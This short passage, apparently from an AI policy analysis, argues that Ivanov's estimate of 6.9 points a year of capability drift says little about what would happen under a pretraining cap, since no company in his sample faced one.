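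Ivanov's drift is similarly limited as a guide to what would happen under a cap. The 6.9 points a year come from a period when companies could improve both pretraining and post-training, and spent money on both. If pretraining were capped, they might put more into reinforcement learning and speed up the drift, or the drift might slow without better base models to build on. His data cannot distinguish these outcomes, because no company in the sample faced such a cap.
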